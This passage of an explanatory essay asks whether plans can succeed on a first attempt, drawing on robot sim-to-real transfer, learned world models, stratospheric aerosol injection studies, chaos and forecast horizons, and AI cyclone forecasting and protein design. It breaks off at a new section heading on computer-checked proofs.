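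Searching a simulator for the best plan is still worthwhile when some plans really are better than others. Suppose the true scores of 1,000 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the simulator's errors. The plan that scores highest in the simulator will look about 46 points better than average but will really be about 23 points better, so it is a good plan even though the planner should not believe its score.

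A single flaw in a simulator can give a useless plan an excellent score. In 2020 Abhishek Kadian and colleagues tested robot navigation both in a real building and in Habitat, a simulator developed at Facebook. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as characters do in many video games, whereas a real robot would get stuck. The navigation policies learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through places where no real robot could go.

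Kadian's team found a correlation of only 0.18 between the policies' success rates in simulation and in reality, so the simulator was nearly useless for choosing between policies. The correlation rose to 0.84 after the team changed the simulator's settings, including the one that allowed sliding. They could make this correction only because they had run the policies on a real robot.

One defence is to test the best-scoring policy in simulations that were not used to select it. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses randomised simulations to estimate how much a policy's score overstates its performance. This catches a policy that happens to suit one set of masses and frictions, but it would not have caught the sliding, which would have worked in every version of the simulator.

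### Four remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. Engineers weigh the robot's parts, time its delays, and adjust the simulator until the simulated robot's movements match recordings of the real one. But they can adjust only the numbers already in the simulator. If it models a flexible arm as rigid, no choice of weight or friction will make the arm bend, and a number adjusted to match the recordings may hide the mistake, as happened with the town that assumed its well was in sealed rock.

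Engineers can also randomise whatever they are unsure about, which robotics researchers call *domain randomisation*. They train the policy in many simulated worlds with different weights, lighting, delays and so on, hoping the real world will resemble one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest building a device that works whichever theory is true.

The most famous early success was OpenAI's robot hand, which in 2019 manipulated a Rubik's Cube after learning to do so entirely in simulation. An ordinary algorithm worked out the solution, and the learned policy moved the fingers. The training program widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the policy coped with the existing range, and the policy practised for about 13,000 simulated years in total. On the hardest scrambles, which required 43 turns and flips in a row, the real hand completed the whole sequence in 20% of its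 attempts and at least half of it in 60%. That was remarkable for 2019, but far too unreliable for anything that people could try only once.

Randomisation covers only the conditions that somebody thought to vary. Varying them very widely can also make a policy too cautious. A robot trained on floors ranging from sandpaper to ice may learn to shuffle across all of them.

When a simulator's physics is wrong in a way that is hard to write down, engineers can learn a correction from real data. They record where the robot's behaviour differs from the simulator's and train a neural network to predict the difference. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a team that did this for fast drones, using a network to add the forces that a standard aerodynamic model left out.

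This kind of correction is most reliable for behaviour similar to that which produced the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the simulation lemma, in which the limit on the error has one part from the learned model and another from how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. Data from gentle flights may therefore be of little use for predicting a steep dive. This is a problem when searching for a better policy, because the search leads away from what the robot has already done.

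A policy can also adapt during use. In one method, a program practises in simulation with full information about the ground and the robot's load, and learns to infer both from the robot's recent movements. On a real hillside it can then adjust its steps when its feet start to slip. Adapting takes a few moments of real experience, so the robot must be able to survive the first slip, and the method would help one crossing a muddy field much more than one jumping a ravine.

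Combining the remedies works better than using any one of them, but Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe still ends with testing the policy in the real environment, adjusting the simulator and training again. Simulation has replaced most of roboticists' trial and error, but they still do the last part in the real world because they can fail there a few times before they succeed. Roboticists achieved the field's many successes under those conditions.

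### Testing robots inside a learned world model

Engineers write most simulators from known equations, but a *world model* is a simulator that an AI system learns from data, often video. Given a picture of a kitchen and a robot's next movement, for example, it generates the picture that should follow. The policy responds with another movement, and so on until the task is over. A person or another AI system then watches the resulting video and judges whether the robot succeeded.

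A learned simulator can have flaws that no programmer put there. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a video game. The program learned a way of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the actual game, about as long as a player moving at random. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more unpredictable, the trick stopped working. The program then survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the game.

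Newer world models imitate real kitchens and workshops well enough to be useful for comparing robot policies. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team ran eight versions of its robot-control model inside Veo, a system that generates video, and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. The scores from the generated videos ranked the versions well but predicted how often each would succeed less accurately.

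A correlation can hide that second weakness. Suppose three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in a world model, and 60%, 50% and 40% of the time in reality. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is 30 percentage points too high. The ranking is enough to choose between policies, much as Los Alamos could use rough calculations to choose between bomb designs. But someone with only one attempt also has to decide whether to make it, and that decision depends on the actual chance of success.

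A world model is also safer for testing policies than for training them. A policy that practises inside the model for the equivalent of years is fully subject to the optimizer's curse, because it can learn to exploit the model's flaws. Policies have no chance to learn those flaws if developers use the model only to compare a few finished ones.

### Fifty steps at 96%

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable robot-control model so far. *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes its trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots successfully picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers 96% of the time.

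*谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the head of Apptronik, the company that makes the robots, as saying that a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model, and that performance fell only slightly when the robots then moved to the real line. He has an interest in saying so, but the 96% comes from working factories and is a very good result for loose parts in a bin.

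It would still be a poor basis for a long plan that has to work the first time. If a plan has 50 steps, each 96% reliable, and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is

$$0.96^{50} \approx 13\%.$$

To have a 90% chance of completing all 50, each step would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

A small uncertainty about the success rate of each step becomes a large uncertainty about the whole plan. As 宋 notes, Google did not disclose how many times the robots attempted the task. If they succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99.9%, and the chance of completing a 50-step plan could be anywhere from almost zero to 95%. With 480 successes in 500 attempts, the chance of completing the plan would narrow to between about 5% and 28%.

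An average can also hide the conditions that matter. Suppose a robot succeeds 99% of the time with dry brackets and 69% with oily ones, and one bracket in ten is oily. Its average is 96%, but someone who relies on it once, on a day when all the brackets are oily, has a 69% chance of success with each bracket. The same model was also much less reliable at some other tasks. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging cup 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time. If the failures are independent, a chore involving all three would succeed about 36% of the time.

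Failures are not always independent, and a plan with many steps can succeed more often when they occur together. If the robot fails at everything on the 4% of days when its camera is badly aligned, and never fails on other days, a one-day plan succeeds 96% of the time however many steps it has. Planners therefore need to know why failures happen as well as how often.

Noticing and correcting errors helps far more. Suppose the robot notices 90% of its failures and can try each failed step once more, with the same 96% chance. The reliability of a step rises to

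$$0.96 + 0.04 \times 0.9 \times 0.96 \approx 99.5\%,$$

and the chance of completing all 50 rises from 13% to 76%.

Robots are getting better at this kind of checking. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* presents a model that uses video of a task to check whether each stage has succeeded and suggest corrections. It was 91.3% accurate in tests of identifying the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of just under a second. That is precise enough for moving on to the next bracket, but stopping a pour a second late can overfill a cup.

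*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) went further by having robots learn from the failures they noticed. Before each action, the robot predicts the result in simple terms, such as "the cup is in the box". If its cameras show something else, it recreates the scene in a simulator and repeats the action there. If the action fails in the same way, the simulator was right and the robot's prediction was wrong. The robot then practises on many rough simulations of similar scenes. If the simulated and real results differ, the problem is the sim-to-real gap, which more practice in the same simulator would not fix.

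Both systems depend on the robot being able to try again, which it can do after dropping a bracket in the wrong container but not after breaking a glass. If half of the failures in the 50-step plan were irreversible, the same checking and retrying would raise the chance of success from 13% to only about 32%.

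## Can models alone justify intervening in the climate?

Roboticists can finish their testing on a real robot, but no one can test a plan to cool the Earth on another planet first. The most studied plan is *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. Over several weeks, the gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which would reflect a little sunlight back to space and cool the surface. The droplets fall out after about a year, so the aircraft would have to keep flying for as long as people wanted the cooling.

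In *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) used four climate models to simulate a programme of stratospheric aerosol injection that started in 2035 and aimed to hold global warming at roughly 1.5°C. By 2065–2084, the simulated programme needed about 12.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year and cooled the Earth by 1.4°C.

### Too small to measure, or too large to be a test

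In these models, each million tonnes released per year eventually cools the planet by about 0.11°C. Releasing 10 tonnes a year would therefore cool it by about a millionth of a degree, far less than the natural year-to-year variation in global average temperature of around a tenth of a degree. Researchers can use a small release to test the equipment and study how droplets form, but not to learn how the climate responds.

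In 2010 the climatologist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that sulphur injection could not be tested without full-scale deployment. One reason was that new sulphur added to a thick cloud makes existing droplets grow, and larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall sooner. Scientists could observe this only by injecting sulphur into a cloud that was already thick, and winds would spread such a cloud over much of the planet.

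Robock and his colleagues' other reason was that natural variability would hide the effect of a small or brief release. The eruptions of Kasatochi (2008) and Sarychev (2009) put about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and nobody could distinguish their effect on the climate from ordinary weather. The researchers thought a measurable effect would require a large release sustained for about a decade. In their simulations, releasing 5 million tonnes a year reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could threaten food and water for more than 2 billion people.

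MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, worked out how long a smaller test would take. They imagined switching the cooling on and off every few years and looking for the same rhythm in climate records, since a small steady cooling is hard to tell apart from other slow trends. After $N$ years, the typical error in the measured effect, as a share of the effect itself, is

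$$\sigma = \frac{1}{s\,u\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $u$ is the strength of the test in watts per square metre, and $s$ is how clearly the effect stands out from natural variation. Their model gave an $s$ of 0.83 for global temperature and 0.27 for rain over India. With a test of 1 watt per square metre, about a quarter of what would offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, it would take 20 years to measure the effect on global temperature to within roughly 25%. Measuring the effect on Indian rain would take about 50 years to within 50%, and about 220 years to within 25%. At half the strength, each measurement would take four times as long.

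A weaker test could still rule out extremes. With 0.4 watts per square metre for ten years, scientists could be 90% confident that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above what they had measured. That margin is wide, but the result would still be useful.

MacMynowski and colleagues showed that a test need not be full-scale, but they accept that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for it. They simulated the test by dimming the Sun and left out the droplets, so their results don't answer Robock's point about crowding.

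### What an eruption can stand in for

Volcanic eruptions provide a partial natural experiment. *Studying geoengineering with natural and anthropogenic analogs* (Robock, MacMartin and colleagues, 2013) discusses them as stand-ins for injection. The best-measured eruption, of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991, put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Earth was about 0.5°C cooler in 1992 and then warmed again as the droplets formed from the gas fell out.

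This is strong evidence that the basic mechanism works, but much weaker evidence about a lasting programme. Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.025°C per million tonnes, less than a quarter of the figure models give for continuous injection. The main reason is probably that the oceans cool slowly, and Pinatubo's cloud was gone before they had finished responding. The physics is sound, but it means that most of the cooling people expect from a programme is extrapolated using models.

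Rain is harder to extrapolate from an eruption to a steady programme. Land cools faster than the sea, and the temperature contrast between them drives the monsoon, so a brief cooling disrupts the rain more than a lasting one. In MacMynowski and colleagues' model, Indian rain changed up to seven times as much per degree of global cooling when sunlight varied over two years as when it changed over decades. The weak Asian monsoon after Pinatubo may therefore exaggerate the drying that a steady programme would cause. An eruption also puts its sulphur into a fairly clean stratosphere all at once, whereas aircraft would keep adding to an existing cloud.

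### Agreement that may be partly luck

Modellers compare their results by simulating the same programme in different models. In the four models Lee and colleagues used, the cooling per million tonnes was almost identical. The models differed much more in the two quantities that are multiplied to give that figure, the amount of haze per tonne and the amount of cooling per unit of haze. Scientists measure haze by its *optical depth*, which averaged 0.15 across the models. Haze of that optical depth would scatter about 14% of the light out of a vertical sunbeam, though most of that light would still reach the ground.

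| Quantity | Range across the models |
|---|---|
| Cooling per million tonnes a year | 0.10–0.12°C |
| Optical depth per million tonnes a year | 0.008–0.014 |
| Cooling per unit of optical depth | 8.0–12.9°C |
| Time the sulphur stays up | 8–17 months |
| Haze at the poles compared with the tropics | 1.5–3.5 times as thick |

The two models that produced more haze per tonne also cooled less for a given amount of haze, so the differences cancelled. Oreskes and colleagues warned that two mistakes in a groundwater model can likewise cancel and give a correct result. Lee and colleagues say the models' agreement on cooling per tonne "may not imply accuracy", partly because the models represent droplets in similar ways and modellers have checked all of them against the Pinatubo eruption.

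Reflective, a nonprofit that supports research into the method, estimated what would happen if the differences did not cancel. Its paper *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty in SAI* combined each model's haze per tonne with every model's cooling per unit of haze, which gave 16 combinations. Leaving out the extremes, the cooling per million tonnes ranged from 0.07 to 0.17°C. Cooling the Earth by 1°C could therefore take 6 to 14 million tonnes a year, instead of the 8 to 10 that the original range implies. Reflective adds that the true uncertainty is probably larger, because all the models may lack the same process.

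Regional results differ more. In all four models, the injection offset most of the extra rain that warming brings outside the tropics. Near the equator, it sometimes reversed the rainfall changes that warming had caused, sometimes made them worse and sometimes created new ones. Warming moved the tropical rain south in one model and north in another. In two models, parts of the Arctic also remained considerably warmer than the target climate.

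More detailed models may help. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) combined global models with simulations fine enough to represent individual storm systems. Contrary to some earlier work, it found no change in tropical circulation independent of surface temperature. That removes one possible cause of changes in rainfall, but rainfall can still change for other reasons.

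The droplets would also damage the ozone layer, because chemical reactions on their surfaces make chlorine more destructive. In *Stratospheric ozone projections under sulfur-based stratospheric aerosol injection*, Bednarz, Butler and colleagues (2026) found that global ozone fell by 1–2% in three models. Per degree of cooling, the loss was about twice as large in 2045–2064 as in the following 20 years, because chlorine from banned chemicals is slowly disappearing. Global ozone increased in earlier simulations with injection at the equator, so whether it rises or falls can depend on the injection location.

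The total surface area of the droplets was about twice as large in one model as in the other two. More worryingly, the standard British model left out the reactions on injected droplets, which are the main way the programme harms ozone. Bednarz and colleagues knew about the omission and reran the model with the reactions included, but anyone who had relied on the original runs would have missed this effect.

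### Correcting the dose each year

People running a real programme could adjust the amount they inject as they went, so they would not have to choose the right amount in advance. In the simulations, an algorithm compares the Earth's temperature with the target each year and then raises or lowers the injection. Suppose planners expect each million tonnes injected per year to cool the Earth by 0.11°C, but the true figure is 0.07°C. To get 1°C of cooling, they start with about 9 million tonnes a year and get only 0.64°C. They then increase the dose until it reaches about 14 million tonnes a year, which produces the full 1°C.

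This is trial and error during the real attempt. It works well for global temperature, which is why every model in the comparison stays close to its target. But a single control can hit only one target. Planners who varied the amounts at several latitudes could also control the temperature difference between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. They would still have no separate control for rain in Kenya or ozone over Chile.

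The best places to inject sulphur also depend on the model. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) found that the optimised plans for an American and a British model differed substantially. In one earlier experiment, the American model needed about 60% of the sulphur at 15° south, whereas the British one needed most of it at 30° north and south. A plan that is best in one model may partly exploit that model's flaws, as the robots did when they learned to slide along simulated walls.

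### Could people stop?

Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet for centuries, but the droplets last only about a year. If a large programme ended suddenly, much of the warming it had offset would return within a decade or two, which scientists call *termination shock*. In Lee and colleagues' models, the Earth warms by about 0.3°C per decade without injection. If 1°C of offset warming returned in ten years, the Earth would warm more than three times as fast, and farmers and ecosystems would have much less time to adapt.

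Supporters of research reply that people could start slowly. If a programme added 250,000 tonnes to its annual release every year, after ten years it would be releasing 2.5 million tonnes a year and cooling the Earth by at most about 0.3°C. A sudden stop would then bring back roughly nine years' worth of ordinary warming, which would be unpleasant but not catastrophic. After fifty years the programme would be offsetting 1.4°C of warming, but people could still avoid the shock by phasing out the injections over several decades, provided they stayed in control throughout.

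An injection programme is easiest to stop while it is small, but people can learn little from it at that stage. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained an algorithm to tell which of five injection patterns had produced a simulated climate. All five aimed for the same global temperature. The algorithm became reliable only 8 to 14 years after the injections began, even though it was trained on other runs of the same climate model, an advantage nobody would have with the real climate. According to an earlier study they cite, detecting that anyone is injecting at all may take about a decade.

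Local harm would take longer to recognise. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that, in most places, detecting a change in temperature would take more than 50 years of testing at 1 watt per square metre, and detecting a change in rainfall would take even longer. A small but lasting shift in rainfall could do a lot of damage over 50 years, even though an effect nobody can detect is probably small in any single year compared with the droughts and floods people already live with.

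Politics could make stopping harder too. Companies that supply the aircraft would lobby to keep them flying, as Robock and his colleagues pointed out, and governments might put off cutting emissions because the programme was hiding the warming. If one country blamed the injections for a severe drought, another that was enjoying cooler summers might refuse to end them.

Several countries could keep spare aircraft, and the droplets last long enough to leave some months to restart an interrupted programme. These spares would protect against an accident or an attack on one airfield, but less well against a world war. They would also give more governments the means to run their own programme. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue the technology for strategic advantage, while rules lag behind. But the Salata Institute's *Who could afford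 to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports research finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

The decision to intervene therefore gradually becomes unrepeatable. People could reverse an intervention fairly easily in its first few years, but nobody can say in advance when reversal would become too dangerous or politically impossible, because that depends partly on emissions and how governments behave.

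### Outdoor experiments and bans in 2026

Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, proposes to approach the decision as doctors approach a new drug, with small trials before larger ones. Dakota Gruener heads Reflective, and Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* sets out the phases:

| Phase | Main activity | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory work and existing observations | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
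| 1 | Releases of about 10 tonnes to watch droplets form | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| 2 | Releases of about 25,000 tonnes a season to see how winds carry them | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |
| 3 | Slow, monitored cooling | Ongoing | Unknown |

Before each of the last two phases, independent reviewers would check whether predictions had improved, whether any plan still looked likely to reduce climate risks, and whether the next step would answer an important question. If any of these checks failed, researchers would repeat the work or stop. Gruener estimates that an informed decision about starting to cool the planet is at least ten years away.

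Reflective says the small releases could reduce uncertainty about the cooling per tonne by about 25%, and the larger ones by up to two thirds. The 25% refers to variance, the square of the spread, so the two figures can't be compared. Cutting the variance by a quarter narrows the range of estimates by only about 13%. The calculation also depends on a guess by Reflective's scientists that small releases would remove half the uncertainty about the largest droplets.

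The estimate for Phase 2 assumes that it would show how large the droplets would grow in a full programme. But its 25,000 tonnes is only 1/500 of the 12.5 million tonnes a year in Lee and colleagues' simulations, so it could not reproduce the crowding that Robock worried about. It would still help researchers learn how winds spread the droplets and how long they stay up.

In September 2026 Gruener placed the field in Phase 0. Researchers have found it hard to go further. In 2021 a Harvard team cancelled a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and representatives of the Sámi people, although the flight would have tested equipment and released nothing. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments. One team planned to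 send milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere on a balloon and then recover the dust.

Private investors are also funding this work. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the start-up wants to sell its technology to governments. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, December 2026) argues that engineered particles could help scientists build the measuring tools they would need before any decision. But a company that profits only if governments deploy its particles has a reason to play down bad results, so somebody else should judge its tests.

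Opponents want to stop the work earlier. Hundreds of researchers have signed a proposed international non-use agreement that would end public funding for developing the technology and ban outdoor experiments. Mexico announced in 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments, after an American start-up released sulphur dioxide from balloons there. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025, partly because of false claims that aircraft were already spraying people with chemicals.

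Researchers' attitudes may be softening. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in Reykjavik in October 2026 that drew more than 250 people from six continents, who were still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

A release of 10 tonnes is harmless to the climate, so the case against it has to be political. Opponents fear that each experiment makes the next one easier to approve, and that governments will cut emissions less if they think a remedy is coming. These fears are reasonable, but if small experiments were banned and a government facing a terrible heatwave decided to start injecting anyway, it would have to rely on models that nobody had been allowed to check.

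### Questions that science can ask but not answer

In 1972, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, called such problems *trans-scientific*, meaning that people can put them to science but science can't answer them. For example, he calculated that testing whether a very low dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by 0.5% would take about 8 billion mice. Engineers might have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to measure directly how often they have catastrophic accidents.

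How quickly droplets grow in the first month after a release is an ordinary scientific question that a few flights could largely answer. Whether fifty years of injection would weaken the monsoon in a particular Indian state is trans-scientific. That question has a true answer, but people could learn it only by injecting for decades, and even then they would have no Earth without injections for comparison. Weinberg also counted questions of value as trans-scientific, such as how much risk of drought in one country is acceptable to prevent heat deaths in another. Gruener agrees that technical evidence is necessary but not sufficient for a legitimate decision.

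Although the question is trans-scientific, people still have to answer it, because letting the planet warm is also an experiment that nobody can repeat, and governments also rely on models to predict its results. Those predictions are better tested, since scientists have compared them with several decades of actual warming, while predictions about continuous injection have no comparable record.

The larger the intervention, the better the models need to be. They are easily good enough to justify releasing 10 tonnes, which would have no measurable effect on the climate even if the models were wrong by a factor of a thousand. A government that committed to releasing millions of tonnes a year would be relying on them to predict tropical rainfall, and models can differ even on whether a region will become wetter or drier.

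## Would far greater intelligence get a first attempt right?

Climate models produce different tropical rainfall for several reasons. Modellers may have left out a process that matters, nobody has measured how droplets grow when aircraft keep adding sulphur to a thick cloud, and simulating every storm takes too much computing power. A much better scientist might discover the missing process by thinking, and might invent a way to simulate storms with less computing power, but would still have to send up an aircraft to measure the droplets. How much a superintelligence could achieve without trials therefore depends on which obstacles it faces.

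| Obstacle | What much better thinking does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing theory | Removes it, if existing data contain the answer | Einstein explained an old puzzle in Mercury's orbit |
| Unmeasured facts | Mostly leaves it, though it helps in choosing what to measure | Nobody knew which guns were in the pillboxes at Dieppe |
| Computing cost | Reduces it, sometimes enormously | Neural networks quickly imitate slow fusion simulations |
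| Sensitivity to small errors | Reduces it slightly | Weather forecasts fail after a week or two |
| Other minds | Reduces it if opponents have habits, leaves it if they choose at random | Nobody can beat a fair coin at matching pennies |

The first three obstacles overlap. The lithium-7 reaction that Castle Bravo's designers missed was an unmeasured fact, but it follows from the laws of physics, so someone with enough computing power might have calculated it. No calculation could have revealed the guns at Dieppe, because the Germans could have installed different ones.

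*The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, sorts the obstacles in a similar way and uses chess to illustrate how much computation a problem can require. Researchers trained a neural network on the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program. The network plays rapid games at grandmaster level without looking ahead, but it is weaker than Stockfish, which searches through possible moves. A shortcut that makes the search unnecessary may exist, but nobody has found it. The essay argues that people often learn that a problem has no shortcut only by looking for one and failing, so even a superintelligence might not know in advance which obstacle it faced.

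The essay also includes questions of preference, which better thinking can't settle because they have no hidden answer to discover.

### How quickly small errors grow

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the exact position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that any real intelligence has to rely on approximate measurements. Small measurement errors usually do no harm, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially, so even an intelligence with unlimited memory and computing power could make reliable predictions only for a limited time.

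If the initial error is $\delta_0$ and it grows at a rate $\lambda$, the error after time $t$ is $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest that the planner can tolerate, $\Delta$. That happens after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0},$$

which is the *forecast horizon*.

Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 3.2°C. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Measuring the starting temperature 1,000 times more accurately would add only about ten doublings, or 20 days, because 1,000 is about 2¹⁰. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days.

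Errors in a forecast of something as small as a single thundercloud can double within hours, so most meteorologists think nobody could forecast a particular day's weather much more than two weeks ahead, however good the instruments.

Measurement is only one source of error. Heninger and Johnson list others, including rounding in the calculation, theories used outside their tested range, and outside influences that the forecaster ignores. Even very small influences can matter. *The Structure of Opacity* cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table would make the paths of perfect balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions.

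Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos also makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, but Heninger and Johnson accept that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. People are fairly consistent in at least some respects. Participants in the digital twin study, for example, mostly repeated their survey answers two weeks later. Chaos might explain some of the changed answers, but so might boredom or a change of mind.

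### Acting without a long forecast

A short forecast horizon matters only if the plan needs a longer forecast. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to become large, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The first atomic bomb exploded too quickly for the weather to affect the explosion.

Planners can often separate the predictable part of an operation from the chaotic part. The Allies knew months in advance that the tides and moonlight would suit a landing in Normandy on 5, 6 or 7 June 1944. They could not know whether the sea would be calm, so they prepared for the whole period and based the final decision on a forecast for the next day or so.

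They can also use statistics. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how often the sea rises above five metres, but not on which dates. Heninger and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, and that a superintelligence might do it better. But they warn that some systems can settle into one of several patterns, or drift unpredictably between them, which makes the statistics unpredictable too. People planning to cool the Earth would want to know whether the monsoon is such a system.

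Another option is a plan that works whatever happens, as when Armstrong steered around the boulders. Nobody can steer a fusion experiment that is over in billionths of a second, but its designers can sometimes make errors grow more slowly. At the National Ignition Facility, small bumps on the fuel capsule grow as it implodes. In 2013 the team changed the laser pulse to slow that growth, and the energy released rose roughly tenfold, although this also compressed the fuel less. The team still needed real shots to find out how well the change worked.

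Chaos therefore rules out some plans, such as one that depends on rain falling on a particular town in six months. It is a much weaker objection to a superintelligence that is free to choose a plan that doesn't need such forecasts.

### One more day of warning

Recent AI systems provide some evidence of what better thinking can achieve with existing data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, a hurricane model from Google DeepMind. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Forecasters used to need about a decade to improve that much.

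The model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. It needs data only on a grid of 28-kilometre squares, far coarser than specialised storm models use. Its developers don't fully understand how it predicts a storm's strength from so little detail. Earlier forecasts were evidently not as good as the available observations allowed, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to look for answers in old data.

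The gain is also about what one would expect in a chaotic system. If errors double every two days, gaining one day is equivalent to starting with an error about 30% smaller. To gain ten days, forecasters would need an initial error 32 times smaller.

For someone deciding whether to evacuate a town, the range of possible outcomes matters as much as the most likely one. In 2025 the model produced 50 possible versions of each storm, and it now produces 1,000. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance of suddenly becoming much stronger, and the model represents that chance correctly. A set of 50 versions would include no such case 61% of the time, while a set of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one.

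The model has also done well on storms that formed after it was trained. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% more accurate than the official American ones, and its forecasts of their strength were about as accurate as the official ones. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed past Hawaii that month, were more accurate overall than any others, but at first they jumped erratically from one run to the next.

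An evacuation is an unrepeatable decision about a single storm, but the model could learn from thousands of earlier storms. A serious fault can go unnoticed when there is no such record to check a model against. Lowry describes an AI model from the European weather centre that was excellent at predicting storms' paths in 2025 but worse at predicting their strength than a simple average of past storms. Its developers found a correction that cut the error to a third when they tested it on the 2025 storms.

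### How often a new protein works first time

Protein design gives a more direct measure of first-attempt success, because a laboratory can make each design once and count how many work. The usual test is whether the protein *binds*, or sticks, to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs must.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports designs for five targets that the models produced by reasoning and writing code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives the figures. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 designs, or about 11%, bound their targets, with at least one success for each target. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialised models worked out the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program,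 reported a 19% success rate.

The GPT-6 models did much better when they started from something that already worked. When they redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 70% of the new versions bound, as did 66% in a similar test with pieces of five antibody drugs. As with nuclear warheads, designers can be much more confident in a new design if it stays close to tested ones.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a higher success rate for new proteins. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave two of the company's models 16 targets, a computing budget and detailed written advice. The models chose how to attack each target, ran existing design software, and ranked the 30 best designs for each target in each run. Two outside laboratories then made and tested them. One target clumped together and gave no usable results. Of the 1,320 designs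 for the other 15 targets, 27% bound to their target.

Somebody with only one attempt would use the design that the models ranked first, and 49% of those designs bound to their targets. Early projects screened between 10,000 and 100,000 designs to find any that worked. Better models have replaced nearly all of those trials, but a single attempt still fails about half the time. A device that needed two such proteins to work the first time would fail about three times in four.

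The failures also clustered. At least 30 designs targeted a protein called MBP, and none bound to it. If each had an independent 27% chance of binding, the chance of them all failing would be less than 1 in 10,000. The designs probably shared some flaw, so making more of the same kind might not have helped.

A protein that binds its target must also reach the right part of the body without doing harm elsewhere before it can be used as a drug. *The Structure of Opacity* argues that even someone who knew every molecular rule would often have to run a trial to find out how a whole body responds.

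### Proofs that a computer can check

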